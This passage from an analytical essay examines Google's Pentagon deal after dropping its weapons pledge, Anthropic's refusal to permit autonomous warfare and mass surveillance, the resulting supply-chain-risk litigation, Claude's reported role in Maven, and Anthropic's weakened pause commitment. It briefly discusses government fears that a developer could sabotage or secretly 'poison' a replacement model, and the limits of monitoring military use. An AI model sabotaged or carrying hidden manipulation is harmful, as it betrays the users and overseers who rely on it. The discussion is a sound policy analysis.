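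Several employees left, including Turner. A Google director followed in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of a BBC report. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that employees can raise concerns through safe channels.

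Liguori had signed an agreement never to criticise Google, even after leaving. She broke it, and in early November an executive told the company's British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees, Breese reported. Dean left in August to start a company. Turner thinks Dean honoured his pledge by leaving, but adds that no public information connects his departure to the deal.

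### Did the promise restrain Google?

The promise probably restrained Google somewhat while it was in force. Google held back face recognition when others were selling it, and gave the principles as a reason for leaving a $10 billion competition. As late as March 2026, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. However, these officials were worried about another staff protest, not the wording of the principles, and Google had decided to leave Maven before it published any principles.

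Google can still refuse weapons work without the list. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among those selected. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Turner writes that Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, it worked because the reviewers knew the technology was for drone swarms. The April deal doesn't require anyone to tell Google when an officer uses Gemini to rank targets, so the company can't weigh the benefits of that use against the risks, which is the test that Hassabis calls fundamental.

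There is also evidence that Google cared about its image. Fei-Fei Li, a senior scientist in its cloud business, warned colleagues before Maven became public that the press might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. She wrote of the company's message about "humanistic" AI, "I'd be super careful to protect these very positive images." But her email was about announcing a contract, and she wrote it months before the principles existed. If the principles had been only public relations, Google would have had little reason to withhold a product its competitors were selling. The Nimbus contract better supports the suspicion that they were, because Google kept a public rule about surveillance while giving up a practical means of enforcing it.

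Google could also have changed its mind for good reasons. The technology and the world had changed since 2018, and a company that has made a mistaken promise should be able to withdraw it. This reading would be more convincing if Google had kept a narrower rule, such as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. DeepMind and several of its leaders had separately pledged not to support such weapons. The timing suggests another motive, since the revision came two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has speculated that the company feared ill-treatment by the new administration, though he said he had no inside information.

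A company that breaks a promise, even for good reason, has to tell the people who relied on it. Some of Google's employees had joined or stayed because of the promise, and their work went into the models the Pentagon would use. Google never announced the April deal to them. Turner, who had spent two months trying to stop it, found out from a group chat at 11.45 at night.

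## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company's limits on use and who may set them

In February 2026, two months before Google signed its classified deal, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. It insisted on ruling out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. By the end of September, one federal court had ruled against the government and another for it.

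### The negotiations

The military seems to have been happy with Claude itself. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always banned the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow.

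In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft clauses about those two. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would now have broken a general rule.

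Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

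### The measures and where they stand

President Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media the next day. The formal paperwork followed in early March and relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Measure | What it did | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out | Lin ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful retaliation, and approved an injunction |
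| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin ruled that he had no authority to do this |
| Designation under a procurement law, section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

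Because the last designation is still in force, contractors cannot use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April when the appeals court first refused to suspend the designation. They can still use Claude for other work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

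The measures frightened customers with no connection to the military. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin suspended the measures in her case in late March, which prevented much of this harm.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The published part of the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to existing rules, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses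 standard for classified systems earlier in February, Axios reported, and Google followed in April.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI said it would run its models on its own cloud systems, keep control of its safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. A filter can block a request without anyone at the company watching, whereas a contract clause only works if the customer obeys it or somebody reports a breach. Anthropic had stricter wording than OpenAI but, as Lin's order shows, very few ways to enforce it.

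### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly about reliability. The company believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. Amodei wrote in a January email to Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. A developer who has watched a model misread instructions in testing has knowledge of its failures that an officer lacks.

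Makers of other products routinely set such limits. Tesla, for example, told drivers to use Autosteer only on certain roads, though it did not enforce this. If Anthropic had privately thought Claude unfit to choose targets and sold it for that purpose anyway, it would have been in a worse position than Tesla. But the reliability argument justifies a limit only while the model is unreliable. If a later Claude made fewer mistakes than soldiers, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse.

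Anthropic's main argument about surveillance was different. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance and that current law does not deal with this. An agency with lawful access to a large collection of location records might have enough analysts to study only a few hundred people. With a capable model, it could profile everyone in the collection without breaking any rule that limited the analysts. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more than its user intended. The company may be right that the law is out of date, but knowing how a model works doesn't give it any special authority to decide what the law should allow.

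The government's best argument is about who has the authority to set limits on use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can replace a president but not Amodei. A commander who relied on six suppliers, each with its own definition of "mass surveillance", would also find it hard to plan.

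The most troubling example comes from Michael, who testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin is right to treat this as an offer to relax the rules, but it would also have meant an officer in the middle of an attack waiting for a private company's permission. The Pentagon understandably found that unacceptable. A fixed limit with no exceptions would have been stricter but less intrusive, because the military could have planned around it.

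The argument for leaving these limits to elected authorities also has a weakness, because an "all lawful uses" clause gives most of the power to unelected officials. The department's own lawyers decide in the first instance what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress has passed few rules on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons for them to apply.

At most, the government's argument justifies buying from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors, which nobody in the case disputed. The government went well beyond choosing a vendor when it forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic and had unrelated agencies, such as the one that oversees housing finance, stop using Claude.

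### Was Anthropic a security risk?

To justify the designation, the government had to show that Anthropic might interfere with military systems. In a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

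The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train a "poisoned" replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applied to OpenAI and Google. It said the difference was that it didn't trust Anthropic, which it blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

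Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The day after the designation became formal, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

The appeals court applied the 2018 law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges were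 not persuaded by the point that Anthropic cannot alter deployed models, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains them. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, and whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

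The majority was right that a customer needs to know whether the next version will do its job. But under its reading, the Pentagon could designate any major AI company after a disagreement over terms, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's promise to keep control of its own filters would seem to be grounds for designation.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive partly because Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained its refusal on the same day. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would drop Claude, which was the only action the appeals court reviewed. But Lin also had to judge the government-wide ban, which the refusal doesn't explain. Her finding of retaliation is therefore convincing for that ban, even if the appeals court majority was right about the Pentagon's own purchases.

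### Claude's reported use in Maven and the strike on Minab

The limits in this dispute were, in Lin's words, "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not see what the military typed into Claude. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for these prompts, but the company had no access to the scores. It would have learned of a breach only if someone in the government or at a contractor reported it.

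Asking about the military's use of Claude was also risky for Anthropic. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, the contractor that supplied it to the military. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for distrusting the company. A supplier can hardly meet a forward-looking duty to know what its product is doing if its customer treats questions about it as hostile.

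The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. The military could still use Claude because the ban included a phase-out period. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the drone-video project Google had abandoned, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

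The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. Press reports say that Maven was running Claude then. Other reports, citing US officials, attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in that conclusion, but nobody has publicly shown that it is false or that Claude played any part in choosing the school.

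According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His claim not to know is believable because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, but the company had accepted those conditions when it sold Claude for classified work. It could have asked the Pentagon to commit to informing it of serious accidents, as an engine maker expects to hear about a plane crash, although the Pentagon's reaction to the question about Venezuela suggests that it would have refused.

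Anthropic's limits would probably have permitted the strike even if Claude had put the school on a list of targets. The company refused to let Claude be used for lethal *autonomous* warfare, and by the military's account, a person approved each attack. How much that approval meant depends on how much time people had to check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each, which might be enough to check a recent photograph if one was available. Planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war, but an officer approving a long list may still grow as inattentive as Uber's test operators did.

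Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried that public officials might be unable to explain a harmful decision because a private contractor had all the knowledge. After Minab, it was the Pentagon that had the records that would show what Claude did, if anything, and Anthropic could not give the families an account of its part.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic kept its limits on customers despite considerable harm to the company, but in the same week it weakened its best-known promise about its own conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The table compares that version with two later ones.

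| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | When it could not meet the safety requirements for more capable models | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme, and only after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | When a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had | It might lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
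| February 2026 | When it judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant | Only if it also judged itself to be ahead of its competitors |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the latest change to Time magazine, arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones determine how fast the technology develops, and the careful one loses its influence over how the industry and governments handle the risks. Anthropic also said that the science of testing was less clear than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

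Chris Painter of METR told Time he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new approach gives outsiders such as METR more to examine, but no power to make the company stop.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause is only useful when pausing hurts the company, and it nearly always will because others are close behind. The new condition removes the promise in those circumstances. If the three leading companies all adopted this condition, at most one would have to stop, and none would if each believed the others were level with it.

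Anthropic handled the change better than Google handled the removal of its weapons pledge. It published the new policy with its reasons, so anyone who had relied on the original promise could see what had happened to it, and it had warned since 2024 that a reckless competitor might lead it to lower its requirements. Anthropic also risked billions of dollars to keep its two limits on Claude. But unlike the promise to pause, which restricted Anthropic itself, those limits restrict what customers may do. Under the new version of that promise, Anthropic's own leaders judge whether the company is far enough ahead to have to pause.
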